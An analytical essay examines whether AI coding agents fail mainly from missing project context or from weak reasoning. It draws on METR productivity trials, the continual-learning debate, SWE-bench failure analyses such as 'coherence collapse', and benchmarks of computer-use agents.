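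Much of what slowed the contractors was unfamiliarity with the project's tools and methods, which were documented somewhere. They often had to find out what DVC was (a program for tracking versions of data) or remind themselves how a statistical method worked. The models knew all this from training and failed for other reasons. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten Python files. It was the easiest issue for the maintainers, but the models never completed it in about 30 runs. METR attributes this to difficulty with the larger context of a real codebase. The contractors and the models may therefore have found the same issues hard for different reasons, and with only five issues, the match between their results could be partly luck.

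### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a different experiment, with 16 developers who already knew their projects, having worked on them for five years on average. The repositories were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed a total of 246 real tasks that they wanted to do. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could also choose not to use AI.

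The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Unwritten knowledge is a natural explanation for the slowdown. A developer who remembers the bank's complaint can change the payment code safely in a few minutes. Working with an agent, the same developer has to explain the delay first or catch the mistake afterwards, and either may take longer than making the change alone. But the trial doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown comes from this. It randomised access to AI, but every developer in it knew their project well, so there were no newcomers for comparison. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed, so causes unrelated to unwritten knowledge may also have played a part. They also warned that many of these causes were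 specific to the setting.

METR had some reason to think that unwritten knowledge was not always necessary. METR (2025) describes a later study in which agents worked by themselves on real repository tasks. METR considered whether the issue descriptions depended on emails or Slack messages that the agents could not see, and concluded that agents could solve the tasks without extra context. Open-source developers also discuss much of their work in public, so their projects are poorly suited to studying a company's private knowledge.

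In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 others joined, for a total of more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates of the change in completion time:

| Developers | Change with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
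| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now point towards a speedup, although both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Those who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

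Self-reports are more optimistic but no more reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median self-reported speedup from AI was 3x. METR staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

The two results for the returning developers are the most useful comparison for the dispute about context. In both, the developers had years of private knowledge about their projects that the agents lacked. If that knowledge had been the main obstacle, better tools should not have changed the result much, yet the estimate moved by 37 points, from a slowdown to a probable speedup. The new developers should also have benefited more than the returning ones, since some of their repositories were smaller and less mature and so had less history to know, but their estimated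 benefit was smaller. Selection and wide intervals make both comparisons weak, but neither supports the idea that unwritten knowledge was the main limit on AI in these trials.

The trials also understate the problem for an agent working alone, because a developer was present in every task and could tell the agent about the bank.

### The dispute over continual learning

People learn about a project by working on it, but current models don't keep what they learn this way. People have disagreed since 2025 about whether that matters for coding.

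Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the knowledge gained by working on a project matters a great deal. He had tried for years to hand parts of his own work to language models. In his 2025 interview with Douglas and Bricken of Anthropic, Patel said that a model can become quite useful during a session as it learns what he wants, but that, unlike a human employee, it loses all of this when the session ends. He also thought that people learn a lot from failing because they notice where they got stuck. Bricken answered that people learn this way only if somebody or something tells them what went wrong.

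According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in a June 2025 blog post and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would have no future if the companies were close to a model that learned as people do.

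Bricken responded to Patel's complaints by asking whether Patel was giving the model enough context, or the tools to fetch it. Douglas was less sure that more context would be enough. Models at the time stored what they learned about a user as text and put it back into the prompt. Douglas called it an open question whether a capable model with good notes could build up everything it needed, or whether its weights would have to change as well. He added that there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do.

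Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, disagrees with Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He thinks researchers will eventually solve it, but the result will be a new type of AI. In the meantime, models with more context, more computing power and better tools can behave as if they were learning, without any change to their weights.

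The payment delay illustrates the difference between notes and weights. If an agent writes "don't retry within 30 seconds, the bank will block us" in a file, the next session can read it. For a single fact with a clear trigger, this works as well as a memory and is easier to check. Lambert's approach is weaker where experience improves judgement. An engineer who has dealt with ten outages gets better at sensing which changes are dangerous, but may not be able to explain how. A note can contain only what its writer could put into words, and it helps only if the model reads it at the right moment.

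Changing the weights would avoid both problems, but learning new things this way could damage what the model already knows. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the present situation to a form of amnesia and argues that methods for learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, from May 2026, is more cautious. It argues that researchers long worked on the wrong problems and that people are still better than AI at this kind of learning.

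In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not one of the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel suggested that coding was a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory that most other jobs don't have. Amodei accepted this description and argued that if a model can read the codebase and then do the work, it has got from its context window what a new employee might need six months to learn.

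This is a good argument about the code, but it doesn't cover knowledge that is missing from the code, and a repository tends to leave out the options a team rejected. Amodei's evidence about complaints is also ambiguous. Developers who use Claude Code know their projects and supply the missing knowledge in their prompts, perhaps without noticing, so a lack of complaints may mean that the model needs little project knowledge or that users provide it.

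Patel objected that developers in METR's first trial had felt faster but had been slower. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous", though he estimated the total speedup at only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Amodei sells the product and so has reason to overstate the speedup, but his estimate is modest and not far from METR's estimate for the returning developers.

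Amodei and Patel were closer on the general question than their exchange about coding suggests. Amodei said that learning within the context window is like human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and more short-term, and that a million tokens could correspond to days of human learning. Patel gave the example of a video editor who spends six months learning what Patel and his audience like. Amodei thought longer context windows could close much of this gap, and called lengthening them an engineering problem. He also thought continual learning had a good chance of arriving within a year or two, but doubted that most of AI's economic value depended on it.

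By Amodei's own figures, a full context window holds much less than six months of experience. But a coding agent may not need all that experience in the window at once. Most changes depend on a few facts from a project's history, and an agent with good notes could look them up. Finding the right facts is the same problem as searching a repository, but harder because the notes may never have been written.

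### A team replaced by newcomers

One reader answered the post *Why Software Automation Is Hard* with a thought experiment in which all but one of a company's dozen experienced engineers leave. The company hires able replacements, asks the remaining engineer to help them, and gives them time to learn the system. The reader argued that if the post's arguments would also prove that this will fail, they prove too much, because companies do recover from such losses. Another reader objected that the post had never called the task impossible, and that the thought experiment assumed away real differences between people and models.

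Both readers are partly right, as the payment program shows. On their first day, the new engineers know no more about the bank than an agent does. The person who took the phone call has left, and the remaining engineer may have forgotten it or may not think to mention it until somebody touches the payment code. One of the newcomers might well shorten the delay, see all the tests pass, and cause an outage. The newcomers can avoid this by asking about everything that looks odd, but answering eleven people's questions will leave the remaining engineer little time for anything else. An agent would face the same problems, and making it more like a person would not remove any of them.

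Continual learning would not remove the newcomers' problems either. It affects what happens to knowledge after a model has acquired it, but the newcomers' first problem is that the knowledge isn't available to them. A model that learned perfectly from experience would still have to ask the remaining engineer or wait for the outage.

After the outage, the engineer who caused it will remember the bank for years, will tell the others over lunch, and will probably be more careful with other code that deals with outside companies. An agent keeps the lesson only if it or a user writes it down. Otherwise, it can make the same mistake in another session the following week. The eleven engineers also need to ask each question only once, while an agent without notes may ask it in every session. Because the engineers remember what they learn, the company can expect its new team to recover. METR's paper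 cites an estimate that new employees take from a few weeks to more than a year to settle in, and many become useful about halfway through. After a year, an agent with fixed weights and no notes would know no more about the project than it did in its first week.

Some of the remaining differences come from how companies use agents. New engineers attend meetings, overhear conversations and see how colleagues react when they propose a bad idea. An agent usually gets a written task and access to a repository. A company could also give it the chat archive and old code reviews, and have it extract the reasons behind past decisions. An agent can read these records far faster than a new employee can, but it would still miss anything that was never written down, such as what was said on a phone call.

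Models also have advantages over the newcomers. They can already use DVC and most other common tools, which METR's contractors spent part of their time learning. Once someone has written a good note about the bank, every copy of the agent can use it immediately, whereas each of the eleven engineers has to hear the story separately.

The new team also depends on its members to judge what they don't know. A careful engineer who finds an unexplained 30-second delay in payment code will suspect it is there for a reason and ask before removing it. Not every agent would ask, since some agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments went ahead without the facts they needed.

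## Failures with the right code in view

An agent can find and read the code it needs and still change it wrongly. Such failures count against premise 2 of the context claim, that models fail on real software mainly because something they need is missing or lost. The near misses in Khatri's small study were examples. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted such failures on a much larger scale in *Coherence Collapse*.

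The researchers analysed 16,758 logs of agents at work. The agents ran on seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and five models from the Qwen3 family. They attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 382 tasks of PolyBench Verified, which covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. They used three harnesses. SWE-agent and OpenHands have special tools for viewing and editing files, while LiveSWEAgent offers only a command line.

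### Where failed runs go wrong

Kim and colleagues compared each failed run with the files and functions that the reference fix changed. They assigned the run to the earliest stage at which it fell short:

- **Search:** the agent opened fewer than half of the files.
- **Reading:** it opened the files but saw fewer than half of the functions.
- **Edit location:** it saw the functions but edited fewer than half of them.
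- **Edit quality:** it edited at least half of the functions, but its change failed the tests.

The table shows where GPT-5 failed, in percent of its failures.

| Benchmark and harness | Search | Reading | Edit location | Edit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 11.4 | 3.2 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 5.1 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 67.6 |
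| PolyBench Verified, SWE-agent | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| PolyBench Verified, OpenHands | 19.8 | 36.6 | 9.9 | 33.7 |
| PolyBench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 16.7 | 54.8 | 4.6 | 23.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, about two-thirds of GPT-5's failures came after it had edited the right functions, whichever harness it used. The share was similar for the other stronger models in SWE-agent, while the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, often failed to find the right files.

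An agent counts as having "edited the right functions" if it edits at least half of the functions changed in the reference fix. The average fix changes 2.1 functions, so an agent that edits one of two meets this threshold. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, the edit-quality share for GPT-5 in SWE-agent fell from 68.1% to 55.8%, but it was still by far the largest category.

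They also tested whether GPT-5 was failing because it didn't recognise the right file. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference fix changed, the harness confirmed that the file was relevant. This raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 66.0% to 70.6%, a net gain equal to about one in seven of its failures. In a second version, the harness confirmed a file if at least three of the six other models had also opened it. The rate rose to 69.0%, a gain that could be due to chance.

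### Why the result changes with the benchmark

On PolyBench, 60.1% of GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent occurred in search or reading, and 31.2% were in edit quality. One category's share of failures can shrink because another category has grown, so the 31.2% figure is not evidence that GPT-5 edits code better on PolyBench. The next table gives the same results as shares of all tasks.

| GPT-5 in SWE-agent, share of all tasks | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
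|---|---|---|
| Failed in search or reading | 3.6% | 32.7% |
| Failed in edit location | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Failed in edit quality | 22.2% | 17.0% |

Search and reading failures were nine times as common on PolyBench as on SWE-bench Verified, while edit-quality failures were only somewhat rarer. Part of that drop comes from the method, because a run that never reads the right function can't be counted as an edit-quality failure. If every successful run also edited the right functions, about 25% of the runs that edited them failed on SWE-bench Verified and about 27% on PolyBench. GPT-5 was therefore about equally good at writing the change on both benchmarks, but reached the right code less often on PolyBench.

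Familiarity probably explains much of the difference, since models can often guess which file to change in SWE-bench Verified's well-known projects. The size of the fixes explains little, since PolyBench fixes change only 2.4 functions on average. Measurement error may also contribute. Kim and colleagues' software identifies functions in the text that the agent printed, and they acknowledge that it can miss complex constructs. If it misses more of them in JavaScript or Java, it will record more functions in those languages as unread when the agent saw them.

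The categories also depend on what counts as the right code. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a wider reference that added every function one call away from the changed ones. This raised the average number of files per task from about one to about 12 and moved 4,379 runs into the search category. Agents rarely open all of these files even when they succeed, so the wider reference includes more code than they need. But the strict reference leaves out code that an agent might have to read but not change. In ContextBench, where programmers marked the necessary code by hand, GPT-5 missed about 40% of the lines. Some of the edit-quality failures may therefore involve missing context.

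### Correct fixes that agents destroyed

Kim and colleagues then sorted the 914 edit-quality failures from the seven models running in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code but its final change abandoned or damaged its own progress. The researchers call this "coherence collapse". In another 33.0%, the agent worked in the right place but got the logic of the fix wrong.

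These labels are rough. A rule assigned them based on how much of the reference fix's text appeared in the agent's edits, and small changes to its thresholds shifted the share labelled coherence collapse from 36% to as much as 56%. The rule also labelled 17.6% of the failures as edits to the wrong function, which is hard to reconcile with a category defined by editing the right functions. Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse the largest group on both benchmarks, but in their tables faulty logic is slightly more common on PolyBench, and also for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified.

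In most of the collapses, the agent edited the right file at least three times without settling on a fix. In one run, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It found the right file and changed it twice. Its next two edits failed because they targeted text that its earlier edits had already changed. GPT-5 then stopped editing that file and made its final change to an unrelated one.

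In 97 runs, the agent wrote something close to the reference fix and later overwrote or damaged it. Thirty of these edits matched the reference closely, and five were identical to it apart from spacing. One of the five came from Qwen3-32B, which had to stop Django from adding a length check to text fields that have no maximum length. It made the correct change at turn 34, but fourteen turns later it tried to make the same change again, replaced a larger block of code, and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. The patch it submitted contained only a test script.

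Kim and colleagues submitted the five discarded fixes to the benchmark, and all five passed. They propose that harnesses save any edit that passes the tests. The potential gain is small, since the five runs are 0.3% of the 1,607 failures they classified in this setting, and all thirty close matches would be 1.9%. An agent on a real job also lacks the hidden tests that show whether the bug is gone. Most of a project's existing tests already pass before the fix, so the agent can't use them to tell when to stop.

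These cases look more like poor judgement than forgetting, which would be a context failure. The median gap between the good edit and the harmful one was only six turns, so the agent probably still had the good edit in its context window but did not recognise that its work was finished. Agents also lost near-correct fixes at about the same rate, 10% to 11%, in short and long runs. If they were losing track as their context filled, the rate should have been higher in long runs.

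The runs with repeated failed edits are harder to classify. They made up 10.5% of edit-quality failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. A filling context could cause the failed edits, but repeated attempts also make a run longer, so the correlation doesn't show the direction of causation. GPT-5 tried to replace text that no longer existed, which suggests it had lost track of the file's current state. It had made the changes itself and could have reopened the file, so the information was available. A better model might have avoided these errors, and a harness that displayed the current text before each edit might also have prevented them.

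### How many of the wrong edits were right

Some of the failed edits may have been correct. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). When a faulty test rejects a correct fix, the run is usually counted in the edit-quality category, because the agent edited the right functions and still failed. Faulty tests therefore inflate this category more than the others.

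The audit did not examine Kim and colleagues' runs, so the size of the effect has to be inferred. GPT-5 failed 170 tasks in SWE-agent, and Kim and colleagues classified 163 of these failures, 111 of them as edit quality. If the 170 included all 138 audited tasks, 48% of GPT-5's failures would be on tasks with faulty tests. At that rate, about 54 of the 111 edit-quality failures would be on such tasks. The table shows how the edit-quality share would change if some of those edits were correct.

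| Assumption | Correct edits counted as wrong | Edit-quality share of the remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| None were correct | 0 | 68% |
| Half of the 54 were correct | 27 | 62% |
| All of the 54 were correct | 54 | 52% |
| All 82 faulty tasks were among the 111, and every edit was correct | 82 | 36% |

The last row is an extreme case, because an agent can also write a wrong fix for a task with a faulty test. Edit quality is the largest category in every other row. The doubt is serious enough that readers shouldn't treat the 68.1% as a measure of bad reasoning, but it probably doesn't reverse the result. It also doesn't apply to the five destroyed fixes, which passed the tests.

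Faulty tests can also hide a lack of context. Besides tests that were too narrow, OpenAI looked for tests that were too wide, which check for behaviour that the task description never mentions. An agent that fails such a test may have reasoned well about everything it was told, and one more sentence in the description might have been enough for it to pass.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but its own review found about 30% of the tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. If that share applies to the public tasks, about 219 are broken, but a model that passes 80.3% fails only 144, so the remaining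 failures are poor evidence about either reasoning or context.

### Fixes at the wrong level

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, collected the logs of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that no agent had solved. Twelve of these seemed easy, since they needed changes to no more than ten lines in a single file. To see what the agents got wrong, the researchers compared the best-performing agents' patches with the reference fix for each of the twelve. The best agent had found the right file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten.

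One of these tasks concerned Matplotlib, a Python library for charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and keeps the original value separately. Each time a program saved and reloaded a figure, Matplotlib doubled the already doubled value, so the resolution went from 200 to 400 to 800. The reference fix restores the original value before saving, in three lines. The best agent opened the right file and understood the doubling. It then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that control the display, when it only needed to keep the doubled value from being saved.

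Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor judgement about the program's structure, usually because the agent treated a symptom instead of its cause. In one of the other two, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it.

If the researchers' interpretation is right, these are clear failures of reasoning on small tasks. But tasks that all 19 agents failed are also where one would expect to find faulty tests. On the twelve tasks, the fix had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass, compared with 1.2 on similar tasks that every agent solved. The extra tests may require a more thorough fix, as the researchers believe, or they may check for something the task description left out.

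An engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation behind the server-management software Kubernetes, reached a similar conclusion without using the benchmark's tests. The engineer had expected success to depend largely on retrieval. In April 2026, the engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of nine Kubernetes bugs that developers were still fixing. The agent worked on each bug with only a search index, with only a copy of the repository, and with both. The engineer then compared the agent's changes with those of the human contributors.

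Agents in all three set-ups often found the right files but made incomplete changes. Fixing one bug required a function to pass on an error so that the code calling it could handle it, but every agent suppressed the error inside the function. In another case, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting routine and missed a second. All of the agents also added a new field when an existing one would have worked. When the description named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three set-ups did well.

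The engineer calls the main problem "scope discovery", meaning that agents don't check what else needs to change. This can count as a failure of context or of reasoning. The agent hadn't found the second sorting routine, so a better search might have helped. But the agent had to infer that a second routine might exist before it would search for one.

Nine bugs are a small sample, and a change that differs from the human one isn't necessarily wrong. The comparison between set-ups is especially uncertain because agents vary so much from run to run. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a test of a prompt that makes models write tersely. The prompt seemed to cut costs by more than two-thirds after two runs, but by only about a quarter after 50. The nine-bug experiment also doesn't support the engineer's conclusion that workflow matters more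 than the choice of model, because every agent used the same model.

### Repositories with the clues removed

Agents may solve many benchmark tasks without understanding much of the repository. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *REPOMIRAGE* that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. They then altered the repositories to make it harder to solve tasks this way, without changing what the programs did.

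The researchers changed the code in three ways. They replaced direct imports with chains of four intermediate files, so that the import line no longer showed where the code came from. They renamed the file that needed fixing and placed similar-looking decoys nearby. They also moved constants from the code into separate data files. They left the bug reports and tests unchanged.

| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, altered | Files opened, original | Files opened, altered |
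|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Average of all eight models | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

The agents opened nearly three times as many files and solved fewer tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at reasoning across files. The alterations may also have made memorized code less useful, since recalling where a Django function belongs helps little after someone has moved the file. Few real projects contain decoy files or unnecessary import chains, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary work.

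Li and colleagues also report a much larger fall, from 66.8% on the original tasks to 25.3% on a new set, but the two sets contain different tasks. In most of the new tasks, agents had to repair a broken import chain, identify which of several similar files the program used, or work out the missing names of constants. The rest were bugs whose reference fix changed several files. Of the eight models, MiniMax-M2.7 scored highest on the original tasks (78.2%) and second-lowest on the new ones (14.8%).

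Even in the original, unaltered repositories, the eight models resolved an average of about 35% of the bugs that span several files, roughly half their average on the whole benchmark. These bugs are probably harder in other ways too, but the gap fits Douglas's view that complex changes across many files are a separate obstacle from missing context.

The same paper also contains strong evidence for the context claim. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a short summary of how the repository had been altered and how the important files were related, GPT-5's success at repairing import chains rose from 11.1% to 81.9%, a net gain equal to about 80% of its failures. Its success at identifying the right file rose from 35.9% to 60.6%. So Premise 3, that supplying what is missing would turn most failures into successes, was true for the import chains. But the summary contained the conclusions agents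 were supposed to draw from reading the files, so the researchers had already done much of the reasoning.

A further experiment avoided this problem. The agent first explored the repository and wrote its own summary, then solved the task with the summary in its context. This improved the results of all four models tested, although they received no new facts. The models could work out at least part of the structure, but they used it better when the harness made them write it down before editing. In ordinary runs on the new tasks, agents tended to do one round of reading after another and were slower to start editing.

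### Changing only the model

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, changing the model affected the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified more than changing the harness did. In SWE-agent, the rate ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and in OpenHands it varied by 31.5 points across models. With the model held fixed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4 points higher in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 3.8 points higher. These results contradict the view that context is the main limit, because a better model in the same harness should then gain little.

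Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the harness matters less with each generation of models, and cite a gap of only 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is between OpenHands and a different harness, Sonar. Their data also include a score of 76.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet in a harness from EPAM, which makes the full range for that model 10.2 points rather than the 3.8 in their comparison. The harness therefore mattered more for that model than their comparison suggests. The range between models is large partly because the oldest ones were so weak.

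METR's time horizons show the same change over a longer period. The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. The twelvefold rise is approximate because METR changed its method between the two figures, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Context windows did not grow as fast as the time horizon. A 200,000-token window would have had to grow to 2.4 million tokens to keep pace, but the largest windows have stayed at about a million. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so the newer models can't have gained much from better access to a company's unwritten knowledge.

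Defenders of the context claim can reply that the size of the context window is the wrong measure. Developers also train newer models to search and to manage their context, so usable context can grow while the window stays the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding passages in very long conversations. Mehtiyev and Assunção's logs also lend this reply some support. Claude 3 Opus typically began editing immediately, while Claude Opus 4.5 first spent about nine steps gathering information. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks.

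Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this reply because we can exclude the runs that never reached the right code. The last column below is calculated from their results for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, again assuming that every successful run edited the right functions.

| Model | Resolve rate | Failure rate after editing the right functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 25% |
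| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 65% |

The failure rate in the last column falls from 65% to 25% across the four models. It would stay about the same if the stronger models were better only at search. The true difference may be larger, since a weak model probably reaches the right functions mostly on the easier tasks. Better reasoning is the natural explanation, but stronger models may also remember more of the published fixes or read more of the surrounding code before they edit. Kim and colleagues could not classify many of the weakest models' failures, which makes the figure for Qwen3-32B especially uncertain.

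Luu's experience suggests that newer 2026 models still fail for reasons other than missing information. He asked agents to build a program that plays board games well, a task with fixed rules and a clear measure of success. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 proposed approaches that could not work. When he tried again with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable, they failed in the same ways and repeated many of the same ideas. Fable did better than the others because it could continue productively by itself after 15 to 20 corrections.

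Luu had no expert knowledge to supply in those corrections, since he knew nothing about programs of this kind when he started with the earlier GPT models, though they could be called context because each was text he added to the prompt. He plotted the program's results, looked for odd patterns, and told the agent to fix their causes. This took about five hours of his time and produced a program for the board game Azul that played better than people.

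## Operating a computer and checking the work

Luu improved his board-game program by running it and studying the results. Programmers also start the application, click through it, read its logs, set up accounts with outside services, and judge whether the result looks right. If an agent can't do these things, the user has to do them, or faults go unnoticed.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, illustrates this with a web form for editing a record's title. A coding agent changes the form's code and starts the application. A second agent opens the page in a browser, saves a new title and reloads the page, but the old title comes back. The second agent reports this with screenshots, and the coding agent tries again.

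Unit tests can miss such a fault because they check small parts of a program separately. Suppose the form sends the new text to the server under the name `title`, but the server saves only text that arrives under the name `headline`. One test checks that the form sends `title`, another checks that the server saves `headline`, and both pass. The agent might also send the server a request from the command line, but if it has just read the server's code, it will use `headline` and the save will work. Pressing the button and reloading the page exposes the fault.

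### Commands and screens

Coding agents are strongest at the command line, where everything is text and an error message often gives the file and line. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) points out that such feedback is less useful for web applications, because terminal output doesn't show how a page looks or responds to a user. Agents also still fail at hard command-line jobs fairly often. OpenAI reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test called Terminal-Bench 4.0.

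An agent operates a screen by repeating a cycle. The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at a position or typing text. The harness carries it out, waits for the page to respond, and takes another screenshot. Changing the title takes at least five actions: click the field, select the old text, type the new text, press Save, and reload.

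Errors can occur at each step. The model may misread the screenshot, or recognise the right button but click slightly beside it, as a smartphone agent does in an example from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The screen may also change while the model is thinking. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, an advertisement drifts across a booking page. The agent clicks where it saw the close button, but the button has already moved.

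Coding harnesses often avoid some of these errors by controlling the browser through a program such as Playwright, which lets the model refer to a button by its label instead of its position.

### How errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of finishing a 50-step job. If the agent notices and reverses half of its errors, the chance rises to about 78%. If it notices and reverses nine in ten, the chance is about 95%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and never caught any. An agent can therefore gain as much from checking its work as from being more accurate.

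The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* did little of this. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

However, the calculation treats every error as an independent slip, and *OSWorld 2.0* found that slips were not the main problem. Agents could generally click and write code well enough, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. In one task, an agent had to record approved purchases while colleagues sent messages that changed the rules. If it missed a message, it could carry out every later click correctly and still produce the wrong result.

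### Where computer use stands in late 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The tasks average 27 checkpoints each, and an agent completes a task only if it earns the full score. Partial scoring gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes.

| Model | Tasks | Partial score | Fully completed |
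|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June version | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 108, June version | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June version | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August version | 65.7% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August version | 70.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August version | 72.6% | Not given |

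The last three rows come from OpenAI's September page. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score and Opus 4.8's 20.6% counts only finished tasks, so the difference doesn't show a tripling in three months. The two models' partial scores aren't strictly comparable either, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra's completion rate can't be estimated from its partial score, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score but Opus 4.7 finished 40% more tasks.

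The harnesses also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent both screen control and a command line for these tasks, while most of the official baselines rely on the screen.

The safest comparison is between models in OpenAI's table. Astra scored 6.9 points higher than Sol and, in OpenAI's simulations, took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. Models are evidently improving fast at the mechanical side of computer use, although these are the developer's own figures.

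Long tasks remained much harder in the June results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison finished any task longer than 163 minutes. Some short tasks were also hard for the agents, including 44% of those that take a person less than half an hour, often because they required quick reactions or a visual check.

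Few of these tasks involve testing software. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs, often bypassing the visible interface. That habit helps in office work but can be useless for testing. An agent that writes the new title directly into the database changes the record without testing whether the Save button works.

### Whether browser testing improves the code

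Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that built web applications over many sessions. According to ZenML's summary of the post, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the agents' unit tests and command-line requests succeeded while features failed for users. When Anthropic gave the agents browser automation, they found faults they had previously missed. The post is Anthropic's account of its own engineering, not a controlled comparison.

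A later Anthropic post, from March 2026, gives a more detailed example. An engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. Working alone, Claude produced one that looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The engineer then added an agent to plan the work and another to click through the running program and report faults. This time the games worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. The planner had also expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, so the improvement can't be attributed to browser testing alone.

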